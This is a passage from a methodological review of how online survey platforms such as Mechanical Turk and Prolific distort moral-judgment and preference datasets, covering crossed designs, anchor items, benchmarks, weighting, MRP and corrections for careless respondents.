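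In standardised units, the default effect was 0.76 on Mechanical Turk and 0.29 on Prolific, and the framing effect was 0.31 on Mechanical Turk and 0.96 on Prolific. A researcher using only Mechanical Turk would have concluded that defaults influence people much more than framing does, while one using only Prolific would have concluded the reverse. A second study found the same reversal.

Carelessness can't have weakened every effect on Mechanical Turk, because the default effect was stronger there. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that attentive people showed smaller default effects and larger framing effects. This makes sense, since someone who isn't reading will probably leave a default as it is but won't notice how a policy is worded. Experience with the experiments increased default effects and reduced framing effects. Mechanical Turk workers were less attentive than average and far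 more experienced. A labelling tool that opens with one of two replies already selected could similarly collect more votes for that reply on a less attentive platform.

Their third study compared only Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and included the trolley problem as well as preferences about risk, patience and returning favours. Answers to both differed significantly between the platforms. The platforms also differed in how well people's descriptions of themselves matched their choices. The correlation between stated and revealed patience was 0.19 on Prolific and 0.03 on Mechanical Turk, so a questionnaire about patience would have predicted almost nothing about the choices of Mechanical Turk workers.

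Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues explain such differences by four traits: reasoning ability, attentiveness, accumulated knowledge, and experience with the task. In the third study, these traits accounted for 63% of the variance in panel effects. In the fourth, adding them increased the variance explained by an average of 30%, compared with 8% for demographics and 21% for personality. Demographics also explained little of the difference between platforms in the AIMS result. Researchers can't use census figures to weight samples by these traits, as they can for age or sex, and attentiveness and experience can change over time.

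#### How much do populations matter?

Krefeld-Schwalb's findings became part of a dispute over whether a result from one population is likely to hold in another. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalysed 86 sets of results to see how much effects vary with the people studied, the design of the experiment and the method of analysis. They used the measure

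*H* = √[(*σ*² + *τ*²) / *σ*²]

where *σ*² is the variance due to sampling error and *τ*² is the variance in the true effect. If *H* is 1, chance explains all the variation between studies. If it is 2, an honest margin of error would be twice the usual one.

| What varied between studies | Number of estimates | Median *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 |
| Experimental design | 11 | 3.36 |
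| Statistical analysis | 5 | 4.08 |

*H* depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the effects vary. If every sample behind the population figure had been ten times as large, the same real differences would have given an *H* of about 1.6 instead of 1.08. But effects also varied more across designs than across populations when measured by *τ*, which doesn't depend on sample size in this way. The median *τ* was 0.06 standard deviations across populations, counting only effects reported in those units, and 0.23 across designs.

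The evidence on design is thin because it comes from only two papers, but both are about morality. In one, research teams designed 12 or 13 different experiments to test each of five hypotheses, some of them about moral judgment. In the other, teams produced 45 designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. This suggests that rewriting the dilemmas in a moral judgment dataset could change an experimental result more than recruiting different people would.

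In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) replied that any estimate of how much populations matter depends on which populations a study samples, since similar samples will produce similar results. They pointed to the 11 panels, where effects had varied far more.

In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) largely accepted the theoretical point, acknowledging that most of their own samples came from Western, educated, rich countries. But they disputed the evidence from the panels and recalculated *H* after removing everyone who had failed either of two attention checks, which cut the first study from 6,438 people to 4,037.

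| Experiment | *H*, everyone | *H*, passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Default effect | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Framing effect | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Less is better (a smaller gift can seem more generous) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Sunk cost (past spending makes people persist) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Local warming (recent heat raises concern about the climate) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Some of this drop is an artefact. Removing more than a third of the participants increases sampling error, which lowers *H* even if the panels differ as much as before. That alone would have reduced *H* from 3.0 to about 2.5 for framing and from 2.3 to about 1.9 for defaults. The rest of the drop is real, so inattention seems to have caused much of the difference between panels, but not all of it. The panels still differed significantly in the first four experiments, and Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues had also reported that their results held when they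 excluded inattentive people.

Three of the 11 samples came from Prolific: a general one, one balanced to match the United States and one balanced to match the United Kingdom. Their results were remarkably similar. In the reply, Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that much of the variation between panels could therefore come from the platforms' own procedures, such as how they screen and pay people. If so, Krefeld-Schwalb's panels show that platforms matter but give weaker evidence of how much populations do.

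The dispute is about experimental effects, so neither side's figures should reassure anyone about average opinions. The typical spread between populations in Holzmeister's data is 0.06 standard deviations, much smaller than the AIMS gaps of 0.14 to 0.45 between two samples of the same population. A psychologist could reasonably rely on Prolific to learn whether a story about a sentient robot increases moral concern, but should be much less confident in using it to estimate how much concern Americans have.

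### When no difference appears

Some comparisons find little or no difference between sources. In 19 of the 70 population comparisons that Holzmeister and colleagues reviewed, the estimated *H* was exactly 1. However, agreement can be uninformative when the panels all fail to detect an effect. The local warming effect was equally consistent across Krefeld-Schwalb's panels, but its average was close to zero.

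Krefeld-Schwalb's third study produced a similar result for preferences. After the team adjusted for the four traits, the platforms no longer differed significantly in how well stated preferences matched choices. The traits may explain the original difference, but that difference was real, and a researcher who hadn't measured them would still have found it.

Average opinions sometimes agree too. One team put privacy and security questions from a Pew probability survey of 4,272 people to two Prolific samples of 800, one balanced only by gender and the other representative. Answers on Prolific were generally representative for some kinds of question, while the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk had declined over the previous five years. This study is more relevant to the nurse question than most experiments because it concerns opinions about privacy and has a probability sample for comparison.

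If a small study finds no significant difference between platforms, that is weak evidence that they agree. With 500 people per platform, each giving one answer to an evenly divided question, a gap of 6 percentage points could fail to reach statistical significance. Detecting a true gap of 2 points four times out of five would take nearly 10,000 people per platform. Researchers who want to combine data from two platforms should report the largest gap consistent with their data and decide whether a gap of that size would matter.

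Researchers comparing platforms should also compare the whole range of answers. In the AIMS survey, 25% of both samples said that sentient AIs are impossible, but 40% of the Ipsos sample weren't sure, compared with 34% of the Prolific sample, which had correspondingly more people who said that sentient AIs are possible. A dataset that recorded only whether people ruled out sentient AI would not show this difference.

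## Study designs that separate platform from population

The AIMS comparison could isolate a platform effect because everyone in it was American. The Canadian and Kenyan datasets don't allow this, because every Canadian came through Prolific and every Kenyan through a local panel. A regression that tries to estimate the two effects separately would look like this:

recorded answer = constant + *b* × (is Canadian) + *g* × (came through Prolific)

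For every respondent, the two terms in brackets are either both 1 or both 0. The data therefore determine only the sum *b* + *g*, which is 13 points. Most software will drop one term and assign the whole gap to the other. Adjusting for age or education doesn't change this unless the researcher assumes that the platforms are alike in everything unmeasured. Separating *b* from *g* requires collecting different data.

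### Crossing countries with platforms

In a crossed design, each platform recruits in each country. Here are invented percentages of people who call the nurse's act wrong:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 62 | 55 | 7 |
| Country B | 53 | 48 | 5 |
| Country gap | 9 | 7 | |

Someone with only two datasets, country A on platform 1 and country B on platform 2, would see a gap of 14 points. The full table shows that this is the sum of an average country gap of 8 and an average platform gap of 6. With the opposite pairing, the platform gap is subtracted from the country gap, so the two countries appear to differ by only 2 points.

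The platform gap is also 2 points larger in country A than in country B, so no single correction for the platform works for both countries. A difference this small is very hard to detect. With 500 people in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for the average country gap and 8.8 for the difference between the platform gaps. Detecting a true 2-point difference four times out of five would take nearly 20,000 people per cell.

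Boas, Christenson and Glick (2018) ran a real crossed study, reported in *Recruiting large online samples in the United States and India*. From October 2015 they gave identical questionnaires in English to at least 1,000 people from each source in each country. The sources were Facebook advertisements, Mechanical Turk and a Qualtrics panel. One question contained a hidden instruction to ignore it and choose a blank answer, and these are the percentages who did so:

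| | United States | India | Country gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 93 | 67 | 26 |
| Facebook | 66 | 32 | 34 |
| Qualtrics | 40 | 25 | 15 |

Americans did better than Indians on every platform, but a team that had recruited Americans through Qualtrics and Indians through Mechanical Turk would have found Indians ahead by 27 points.

### Why the 8 points may still be wrong

Crossing removes a platform's error only if that error is the same in both countries. Suppose the true figures in the invented example are 57% in country A and 40% in country B, a population difference of 17 points. In country B, both platforms mainly attract graduates, who condemn the nurse more often than other people do, so the recorded figures rise to 53% and 48%. In country A, the platforms are off by only a few points, at 62% and 55%. These recorded figures are the same as in the original table, and the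 8-point population difference they give is less than half the real one. The platforms' similar behaviour in the two countries does not reveal this error, because in country B they are both wrong in the same direction.

In the study by Boas and colleagues, Indian respondents from all three sources had, on average, between an undergraduate and a master's degree. Their average monthly income was 10,000 to 20,000 rupees, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 in a nationally representative sample. Adding a fourth online source would probably have brought in more people with similar education and income.

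A platform can also recruit very different people in different countries. In the first American Facebook sample, 90% of respondents were 55 or older, because Facebook's algorithm had targeted the age group that completed the survey most cheaply. The Indian Facebook sample had an average age of 27. Mechanical Turk workers were politically to the left of the general public in the United States and to the right of it in India. Qualtrics came closest to the public's politics in the United States but was often furthest from it in India, so a platform's good record in one country is weak evidence that it will do well in another.

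*A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* recommends drawing a diagram of the assumed causes before comparing populations, and gives graphical rules for deciding which analysis those assumptions justify. For the nurse question, the diagram would have one arrow from education to joining the platform and another from education to the verdict. If education affects joining more strongly in Kenya than in Canada, the crossed design alone isn't enough.

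### Anchor items

An anchor item is an identical question included in several datasets. It takes each respondent only a few seconds to answer, and it rules out differences in the questions, apart from translation, as an explanation for different answers across datasets. On its own, it does not control for differences in who answered.

An anchor with a known answer can be used to correct other questions only if the platform shifts them all equally, which is unlikely. With this method, a team whose sample overstates the anchor by 5 points would subtract 5 points from every other question. Pew's opt-in samples from 2021 greatly overstated the receipt of food stamps but came close to actual election turnout. The team would therefore make a large correction to the nurse question if its anchor was food stamps, but a negligible one if its anchor was turnout.

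Anchors should therefore resemble the questions of interest. When Pew Research Center compared nine opt-in samples with its own panel, nearly the same share of each had a driver's licence, but the share who knew that Republicans controlled both houses of Congress ranged from 52% to 78%. A team that used only the driver's licence as an anchor would have judged the samples interchangeable. For the nurse question, a better anchor would have been whether people worried about computers and technology invading their privacy. In most samples about 27% did, compared with 21% in one sample and 34% in Pew's panel.

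Researchers who compare cultures often test whether a set of questions is "invariant", meaning that the questions relate to one another, and to the attitude behind them, in the same way in each group. *Methods in causal inference part 3* explains why these tests can't fix biases from how a study selected its participants. Graduates in Nairobi and Toronto may understand a set of privacy questions identically without representing Kenya and Canada.

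### Probability samples as benchmarks

Asking a probability sample in each country the same question shows how far each platform's responses are from the best available estimate of that country's views. This is usually the most expensive control, and some countries have no probability panel to hire.

If the benchmark includes the nurse question, the team can compare the two probability samples directly and doesn't need platform data for that question. A benchmark is therefore most useful when a few of its questions help a team judge a hundred others that only platform members answered.

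Researchers can save money by copying questions from an existing public survey. Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025) did this in *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents*, comparing time diaries they collected from 136 people on Mechanical Turk and 156 on Prolific with 468 diaries from the same period in the government-run American Time Use Survey. The World Values Survey could serve a similar purpose for moral questions, although its answers may be several years old.

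Another difference is that many public surveys use interviewers. Ng, Erdembileg and colleagues note in *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* that people admit to more socially undesirable behaviour online than in person. Respondents might similarly condemn the nurse more firmly when face to face with an interviewer.

Benchmarks also contain errors. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, combined 44 studies from 12 countries that had checked such panels against other sources. The panels' estimates differed from those sources by an average of 23% in relative terms, so a true 10% might come out as 7.7% or 12.3%. Relative errors tend to be largest for rare behaviours, so a figure such as 58% would normally be off by a much smaller proportion. But the average error was about 19 percentage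 points higher on highly sensitive topics than on topics that weren't sensitive, which is worrying for datasets about sex, religion or the end of life.

### The same people on two platforms

Some people have accounts on two platforms. If they answer the same question differently on each, the difference can't come from who joined, so it must come from pay, rules, the interface or the passage of time. Starting half of them on each platform ensures that anything that changes between the two sessions affects both platforms equally.

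Having the same people answer on both platforms keeps the required sample relatively small. About 14% of the ratings in Rehren's study of moral dilemmas crossed the midpoint within a week. If verdicts on the nurse are about as unstable, and switches in each direction are equally common, 300 people who answer on both platforms would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 8 for two separate groups of 300.

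Suppose results from the two platforms differ by 7 points in country A, but people with accounts on both shift by only 2 points between platforms. About 5 points would then come from who joins, if everyone else would also shift by 2. That assumption is questionable because people who join several panels are unusual. MeasuringU reports that they know more brands than average and say they are more likely to buy products, and that those who also take a lot of surveys tend to be inattentive. The study also excludes anyone who turned down Prolific because of its video check.

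There may also be too few people who use both platforms to recruit. Research Live's *Multiple panel membership 'doesn't affect quality'* describes an older American study in which combining two panels produced 2% to 19% duplicates, averaging well below 10%. To find these people, researchers must ask participants about their other accounts and link their answers, which some will refuse.

Overlap between panels can spoil other designs if researchers don't check for it. Morning Consult's *Collecting Unique, High-Quality Respondents in Today's Online Sample Marketplace* reports that 65% of one panel's responses consistently came from that panel itself, but less than 5% of another's did. A researcher who bought samples from two such companies might get both from the same supplier.

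### Varying pay at random

Comparing a well-paid study on one platform with a badly paid one on another mixes the effect of pay with other differences between the platforms. To separate them, a researcher can randomly offer people on the same platform either $1 or $2. If people see the amount before they accept, the result reflects both who takes part and how hard they try. To isolate effort, the researcher can advertise $1 to everyone and, once people have started, tell a random half that they will get another dollar.

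Randomly assigning pay to a platform's members costs little more than the extra pay. Albert and Smilek raised pay and tightened entry rules on Mechanical Turk together, so their study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Random assignment to four groups, combining low or high pay with loose or strict rules, could have done so. But randomizing pay can't show what a platform's reputation system does, because the researcher can't switch that system off for half the members.

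Equalizing pay across platforms is difficult. Facebook has no built-in way of paying respondents, so Boas and colleagues used a raffle. American respondents had a 1-in-500 chance of winning a $499 iPad, worth about $1 on average, and Indian respondents had a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a $309 iPad, worth about 31 cents. These amounts matched the average payment on Mechanical Turk, but a raffle may attract people who like taking risks. Qualtrics couldn't tell the researchers what its respondents earned, only that it was generally a third of what the client paid.

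### Identical screening and dates

Applying the same checks on every platform at least prevents the researcher from creating a difference by filtering one sample more strictly than another. Consistency also matters because the checks may affect answers. Ng and colleagues cite one study in which attention checks made people deliberate more, and another in which they didn't change answers on rating scales.

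Using the same screening rules on every platform doesn't produce equally good samples. Kay (2025) gave people on three platforms pairs of statements that contradicted each other. For most pairs, people on Connect and Prolific who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with the other. On Mechanical Turk, answers were positively correlated for over 96% of the pairs, and neither attention checks nor admitting only workers with strong records fixed this. The same rule can also exclude very different shares of people. Removing everyone who failed to follow the hidden instruction used by Boas and colleagues would have excluded 7% of the American Mechanical Turk sample and 75% of the Indian Qualtrics sample. Screening also wouldn't reliably exclude AI agents, which can pass ordinary quality checks.

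Matching dates also takes planning, because samples fill at different speeds. Boas and colleagues collected nearly 1,000 American responses on Mechanical Turk within four hours, while the Indian sample took more than six weeks. A major data breach in the fifth week could have changed Indian opinions about the nurse after every American had answered. Releasing a few dozen places a day on the fast platform avoids this problem and also reaches people who aren't online on a particular afternoon.

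### Repeated waves

Repeating a crossed survey every year helps distinguish a change in opinion from a change in the participant pool. If condemnation of the nurse in country A rises from 62% to 66% on platform 1 and from 55% to 59% on platform 2, opinion has probably shifted. If it rises only on platform 1, the more likely cause is a change in that platform's members or rules.

Each wave costs as much as the last, and a change that affects both platforms at once can still mislead, for example if members of both start using the same chatbot. Inviting the same people back keeps membership constant, but some drop out and the others gain practice, so it is better to add some new respondents each time. A team that can't afford two platforms every year should at least run both in the year it switches.

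### Recording evidence of AI use

Researchers comparing platforms should send everyone to the same survey page and record the same signals there, because a platform's own AI checks don't allow a fair comparison. Prolific runs its bot check only when the researcher enables it and uses one of a few supported survey tools, so studies on other tools produce no flags, however many AI agents took part.

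Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* gives exact definitions that a team could adopt. A written answer counts as typed if the respondent made at least one keystroke and pasted nothing, the text never jumped by more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes, and the median gap between keystrokes was over 75 milliseconds. In another check, the respondent watches a short video that shows four numbers one after another and types them.

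These records are easy to collect but require the respondents' consent. They also do not reveal when someone reads the question to a chatbot on a phone and clicks on its answer. This is a serious gap for datasets of choices, since much of the AI assistance that Sehgal and colleagues observed involved choices or ratings.

### Recruiting in two stages

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared answers from people on online platforms with answers from AI agents and from people in a laboratory. They found high-quality data on some platforms but not on others. They propose recruiting broadly for a short baseline study, then inviting only the participants who did well in it to the main study.

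If researchers screen participants with a baseline study instead of filtering at the end, they don't pay for a long set of moral judgments from someone who can't copy four numbers from a video. People also have less opportunity to lie to qualify if they don't know what the researchers are selecting for.

Adding a screening stage takes time and money. Boas and colleagues used one to find older Americans on Mechanical Turk. They paid 7 to 10 cents for a screening survey, collected 4,000 responses over about five weeks, then invited every respondent over 40 and obtained 626 completed surveys. Each completed survey cost $2.13 including the screening, compared with $1.38 for their original sample.

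#### Whom the second stage loses

The final sample contains only people who pass the checks, are invited back, and return. Both the checks and the need to return can remove sincere people. For example, one of Survey Data Quality Lab's checks fails any response that shares a device with another, so two sisters who take turns on one phone would both fail.

In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 sincere Kenyans answer on laptops and 300 on phones. Half of the laptop users and 70% of the phone users think the nurse did wrong, so the true figure is 56%. If 90% of laptop users and 60% of phone users pass the baseline checks, and 80% of those laptop users and 50% of those phone users return, the main study will have 504 laptop users and 90 phone users. The measured figure will be 53%, and phone users will have fallen from 30% of the sample to 15%. If nearly all the Canadians use laptops, this loss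 will distort the gap between the countries.

If the baseline study includes a few moral questions, the researcher can detect some of this damage by comparing the answers of people who passed and returned with those of people who passed but didn't return. Comparing people who passed with people who failed is less informative, because some of those who failed were clicking at random.

### A minimum design for a small budget

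A team that already has data from country A on platform 1 and country B on platform 2 needs only one more sample, from country A on platform 2. In the invented example, this adds the 55% figure and splits the 14-point gap into 7 points between platforms within country A and 7 points between countries on platform 2. For the nurse question, the team would need to find a panel company that works in both Kenya and Canada. The new sample must use the original wording, and if the old data are more than a few months old, the team should also repeat a small part of the original data collection.

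A team starting from scratch should survey all four combinations of platform and country. With 400 people in each, the country gap averaged across platforms has a margin of error of about 5 points. A five-minute survey at $12 an hour costs $1 per person, or $1,600 before platform fees. If the budget won't cover this, surveying fewer people in every combination is better than dropping the second platform, because even a precise estimate from one platform can't separate the platform's effect from the population's.

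The survey should contain the moral questions, two anchor items with official figures in both countries, and two moral anchors from a public probability survey. It should also include two early attention checks, one repeated question, and one short written answer with records of pasting and typing. The team should collect all four samples over the same two weeks, with the same screening and similar hourly pay by local standards. Randomly assigned pay, people with two accounts, and repeated waves can wait until a first study finds a platform gap large enough to need explaining.

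If no platform works in both countries, the team can still compare each sample with a benchmark. If there is no benchmark either, the team should report the gap as a difference between two datasets, not between two countries.

### What a dataset has to publish

Díaz and colleagues propose that dataset builders document how they formulated the task, selected annotators, chose a platform, analysed the data, and released and maintain the dataset. For someone who later wants to compare two datasets, the most useful facts are these:

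| What to publish | Why a later researcher needs it |
|---|---|
| The platform for each respondent, and the panel that supplied them | To compare pools, and to notice when two companies share a supplier |
| The country and date of each answer | To match samples in time |
| The task's title, the advertised pay and the median time taken | To judge who would have accepted, and to copy the offer |
| Entry rules, and how many people started, finished, failed and dropped out | To see whom the process lost |
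| Exact wording in every language, with all options and any rubric | To reuse questions as anchor items |
| Every answer, including excluded ones, with its quality flags | To apply one set of filters to both datasets |
| A random code for each respondent | To find heavy contributors and people who contradict themselves |
| Which AI checks ran, and on which questions | To tell "no AI found" from "nobody looked" |

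Most of this information is free to collect, but nobody can reconstruct it once a platform closes or a supplier deletes its records. Some of it could identify respondents. For example, a 71-year-old Kenyan surgeon is easy to find in a file of 400 people, and detailed typing logs may be recognisable too. Publishing only age bands, broad occupations and a pass or fail for each typing check protects respondents while keeping nearly everything a comparison needs.

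## Statistical adjustment and what it can recover

Someone who downloads the Canadian and Kenyan answers years later can't recruit the missing samples, but they can still adjust the figures. Different methods address different terms of the accounting identity. All of them fill gaps in the data with assumptions, some of which are easy to overlook.

### Weighting to census margins

Weighting makes members of underrepresented groups count for more and members of overrepresented groups count for less. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, give the standard formula:

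weight = *P* / *S*

where *P* is a group's share of the population and *S* is its share of the sample. When the groups are combinations of traits, such as women under 30 with a degree, the method is known as poststratification. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which applies it to web pages instead of people, sets out its two assumptions. The researcher must know the size of each group in the population, and the sampled members of a group must resemble the members who weren't sampled. Census tables usually take care of the first assumption, but nothing guarantees the second.

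Suppose 20% of Kenyans have a degree, and that 70% of graduates and 55% of other people think the nurse did wrong. The true figure is then 58%. Half of each education group is privacy-minded, and these people condemn the nurse 40 points more often than the rest of their group. A panel that asks only for an email address attracts too many graduates and too many privacy-minded people:

| | Population | Panel, unweighted | Panel, weighted on education |
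|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Privacy-minded people | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Think the nurse did wrong | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Each graduate gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, and everyone else gets 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. This removes 6 of the 14 points of error. The other 8 points remain because privacy-minded people make up 70% of both education groups, and panel members were never asked about privacy.

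Like quotas, weights can remove an error that was offsetting another. If a second panel requires a video check, so that 60% of its members are graduates but only 30% are privacy-minded, its unweighted figure is 56%, and the same weights lower it to 50%. The researcher can't tell from the data whether weighting has made the estimate more or less accurate.

Census tables often give the totals, or "margins", for each trait separately. Researchers then use raking, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches every margin. A raked sample can have the right number of women and of graduates but still too few women without degrees.

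Large weights also make estimates less precise. If 30 people in a sample of 1,000 have to represent 30% of the population, each counts as 10 people, and the weighted sample is only about as precise as an unweighted one of 285. A few false answers about education among those 30 would greatly affect the estimates. Misreported traits may also be one reason weighting failed to recover group differences on open Mechanical Turk in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues.

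### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Someone who weights on age, sex, education, region and religion at once can easily have more than a thousand combinations, many of them with no respondents. Multilevel regression with poststratification deals with this by estimating each combination, or cell, partly from similar cells. A regression first predicts the answer from people's traits. The researcher then estimates every cell, roughly as

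cell estimate = (*n* × the cell's own average + *k* × the regression's prediction) / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of respondents in the cell, and *k* is larger when similar cells give similar answers. Finally, the researcher averages the cells according to their size in the census.

Suppose *k* is 24 and the regression predicts that 60% of a group will condemn the nurse. If the group's cell contains four people and all of them condemn the nurse, the estimate is 66% instead of 100%. If the cell is empty, the estimate is the regression's prediction. This makes estimates for small groups much steadier, but it also pulls the estimate for a small group with truly unusual views towards everyone else's.

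The method still assumes that participants answer like nonparticipants with the same traits. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for estimating public opinion from social media users, relies on a similar assumption when it fills in answers for incomplete quotas.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, apply the idea to preference data. The three authors work for Prolific, which supplied all 23,404 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to two AI models at once and chose the better one or declared a tie. The statistical model gives every AI model a general skill level and adds adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. If *η* is the resulting advantage of model A over model B, then

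chance of choosing A = e^*η* / (e^*η* + e^−*η* + *ν*)

where *ν* reflects how readily people declare ties. The team then averaged the adjustments using census shares.

Age affected the rankings most. An AI model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. One Mistral model came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A sample with too many young people would therefore have overrated it, and weighting on age corrects that.

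Statistical adjustment doesn't make Prolific's older members typical of older people. A 70-year-old who takes paid studies online may well prefer different chatbots from one who doesn't. Petrova and colleagues also left education and gender out of their adjustments and acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Correcting for careless answers

Weighting assumes that people meant what they answered. To correct for those who didn't, a researcher can solve the earlier mixture formula for the true share:

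true share = (observed share − *c* × *q*) / (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the share of careless respondents and *q* is the share of them who say yes. Suppose 15% of respondents click at random between yes and no. A view held by 4% of careful people would then show up at 10.9%, and one held by 60% would show up at 58.5%. Here is what the correction gives when the estimate of *c* is slightly wrong:

| Estimated careless share | Corrected figure for the rare view | Corrected figure for the common view |
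|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.6% | 59.7% |
| 15% (correct) | 4.0% | 60.0% |
| 18.6% | 2.0% | 60.4% |
| 21% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The correction is safe for the common view but makes little difference there. For the rare view, an error of 3 or 4 points in *c* can halve the corrected estimate.

Errors of this size are realistic. In simulations for *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* where careless people answered unusually consistently, the method estimated their share at 18.6% when it was really 15%. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* reports that its own method underestimated the share by about 3 points, while a traditional method missed by up to 6 points in either direction. Mistakes about *q* are just as harmful. If careless people say yes 60% of the time and the researcher assumes 50%, the corrected figure for a rare view will be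 too high.

#### Estimating the careless share

The failure rate on one attention check is a poor estimate of *c*. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 69% to 81% of respondents passed each of four checks. The checks correlated with each other at only 0.41 to 0.47, so the choice of check would have greatly affected who counted as careless.

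Three attention checks are enough to estimate the share of respondents who are attentive, even if every check misclassifies some people. With three checks, there are seven unknowns: the attentive share, and the pass rates of attentive and inattentive people on each check. Respondents can produce eight patterns of passes and failures, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent figures. Two checks would provide only three figures for five unknowns.

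The method assumes that, among equally attentive people, passing one check is independent of passing another. Three long, convoluted checks would violate this assumption, because a careful person who reads slowly might fail them all. An AI tool that passes all three for someone who never read the survey would also violate it.

When Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment on whether a university should allow a Ku Klux Klan rally, they estimated that the news article's framing had a larger effect on attentive people than on those who passed the checks. Discarding everyone who fails the checks therefore doesn't necessarily give the result for attentive people.

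Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, correct for inattention without measuring any individual's attention. They study surveys that protect privacy by pairing two statements, such as "I would bribe a police officer" and "my mother was born in October, November or December". Respondents say only whether exactly one of the statements is true. The researcher can estimate how many people would bribe an officer because the frequency of such birthdays is known, but random answers push the estimate towards 50%. Atsusaka and Stevenson add an anchor question about something whose true frequency is also known, and use the error in that estimate to correct the main one.

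The same idea works for ordinary questions about rare views. In Mercer's opt-in survey, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station. Almost none of them can have done so, so this 10% directly estimates *c* × *q*. If 14% of the same people endorsed some extreme moral view, subtracting 10 leaves 4, and dividing by 1 − *c* gives 5.0% if 20% of them were careless or 4.6% if 12.5% were. The researcher therefore no longer needs to know *c* precisely. This assumes that careless people say yes equally often to both questions, which might not be true of people who claim to be astronauts as a joke.

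Estimates of how many people hold a rare view can be very wrong. Polarization Research Lab reports that earlier estimates of Americans' support for political violence had a median of 18.5%, compared with 2.9% in a newer study. The newer study also used more specific questions, so careless answers don't explain the whole drop.

### Testing whether an item works alike on both platforms

Some differences in answering are not careless. People might hold the same view but read a question differently, or prefer different parts of a rating scale. Tests of measurement invariance look for this by comparing several items that are supposed to measure one underlying view. They assume that, for each item,

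answer = intercept + loading × underlying view + random error

An item's loading is how much the answer rises as the underlying view gets stronger, and its intercept is the expected answer when that view is at zero on the scale. If loadings match across platforms (metric invariance), researchers can compare how the view relates to other variables, such as age. To compare average views, they also need the intercepts to match (scalar invariance).

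The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a widely used survey of moral values, has six items meant to measure loyalty, all rated on six-point scales. One is "I am proud of my country's history". Suppose two platforms' members are equally loyal on average, and average 4.0 on each of the other five items. On the history item, one platform averages 4.1 and the other 3.3, perhaps because the second has more immigrants, who may wonder which country the item means. Equally loyal people answer this item differently, so including it would make the second platform look 0.13 points less loyal on the six-item average. A researcher can drop the item or let its intercept differ between platforms, and compare the platforms on the other five.

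An item's failure doesn't show what caused it. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) cites a study of 27 countries that found little support for the questionnaire's five-part structure, and another that couldn't establish scalar invariance between Black and white Americans. If the history item failed in a comparison of Canadians on Prolific with Kenyans on a local panel, the cause could be the country as easily as the platform.

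Carelessness alone can also make items fail. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) gave a paper questionnaire to 1,112 Turkish students, 126 of whom missed an instruction to choose "neutral". Loadings matched between those students and the rest, but intercepts didn't. All six reverse-worded items were among the ten that careless answers distorted most. Two platforms with different shares of careless members could therefore fail the test even if their careful members agreed about everything.

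The test can also pass when it shouldn't. If members of one platform rate every item half a point higher because they like to agree, the difference will appear in the model as a more strongly held view. Including reversed items helps, since agreeing with those counts against the view. The test can't be run on a dataset with only one question about the nurse.

### One model for several datasets

A researcher with many datasets can analyse them together in a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate contribution from each source of variation:

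log-odds of answering "wrong" = constant + population + platform + item + person

The person term captures how strict someone is in general, and the item term captures how readily everyone condemns a particular act. What the model can estimate depends on how the datasets overlap:

| Term | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| Person | Several answers from each person |
| Item | Several items, with some in more than one dataset |
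| Population and platform, separately | Populations that appear on more than one platform and link the datasets together |
| A platform effect that varies by population | The same platforms in several populations |

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, fitted a model of this kind to ratings of AI replies by 1,095 Americans and Germans. The model had terms for country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, and for each person and item. Everyone came from Prolific, so the model couldn't have a platform term, and its country term includes any difference between the kinds of people who join Prolific in the two countries.

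The person terms don't capture influences that a platform's members share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest, but haven't tested, that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction, so adding annotators wouldn't average the bias away. If this happens at one labelling company, the bias would be part of the platform term, or of the population term where the two can't be separated.

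#### How a prior fills the gap

An ordinary regression can't split the 13 points between country and platform because the Canadian and Kenyan datasets don't overlap. A Bayesian hierarchical model will still estimate both, because it starts with a prior for each term, meaning a range of values the researcher considers plausible beforehand.

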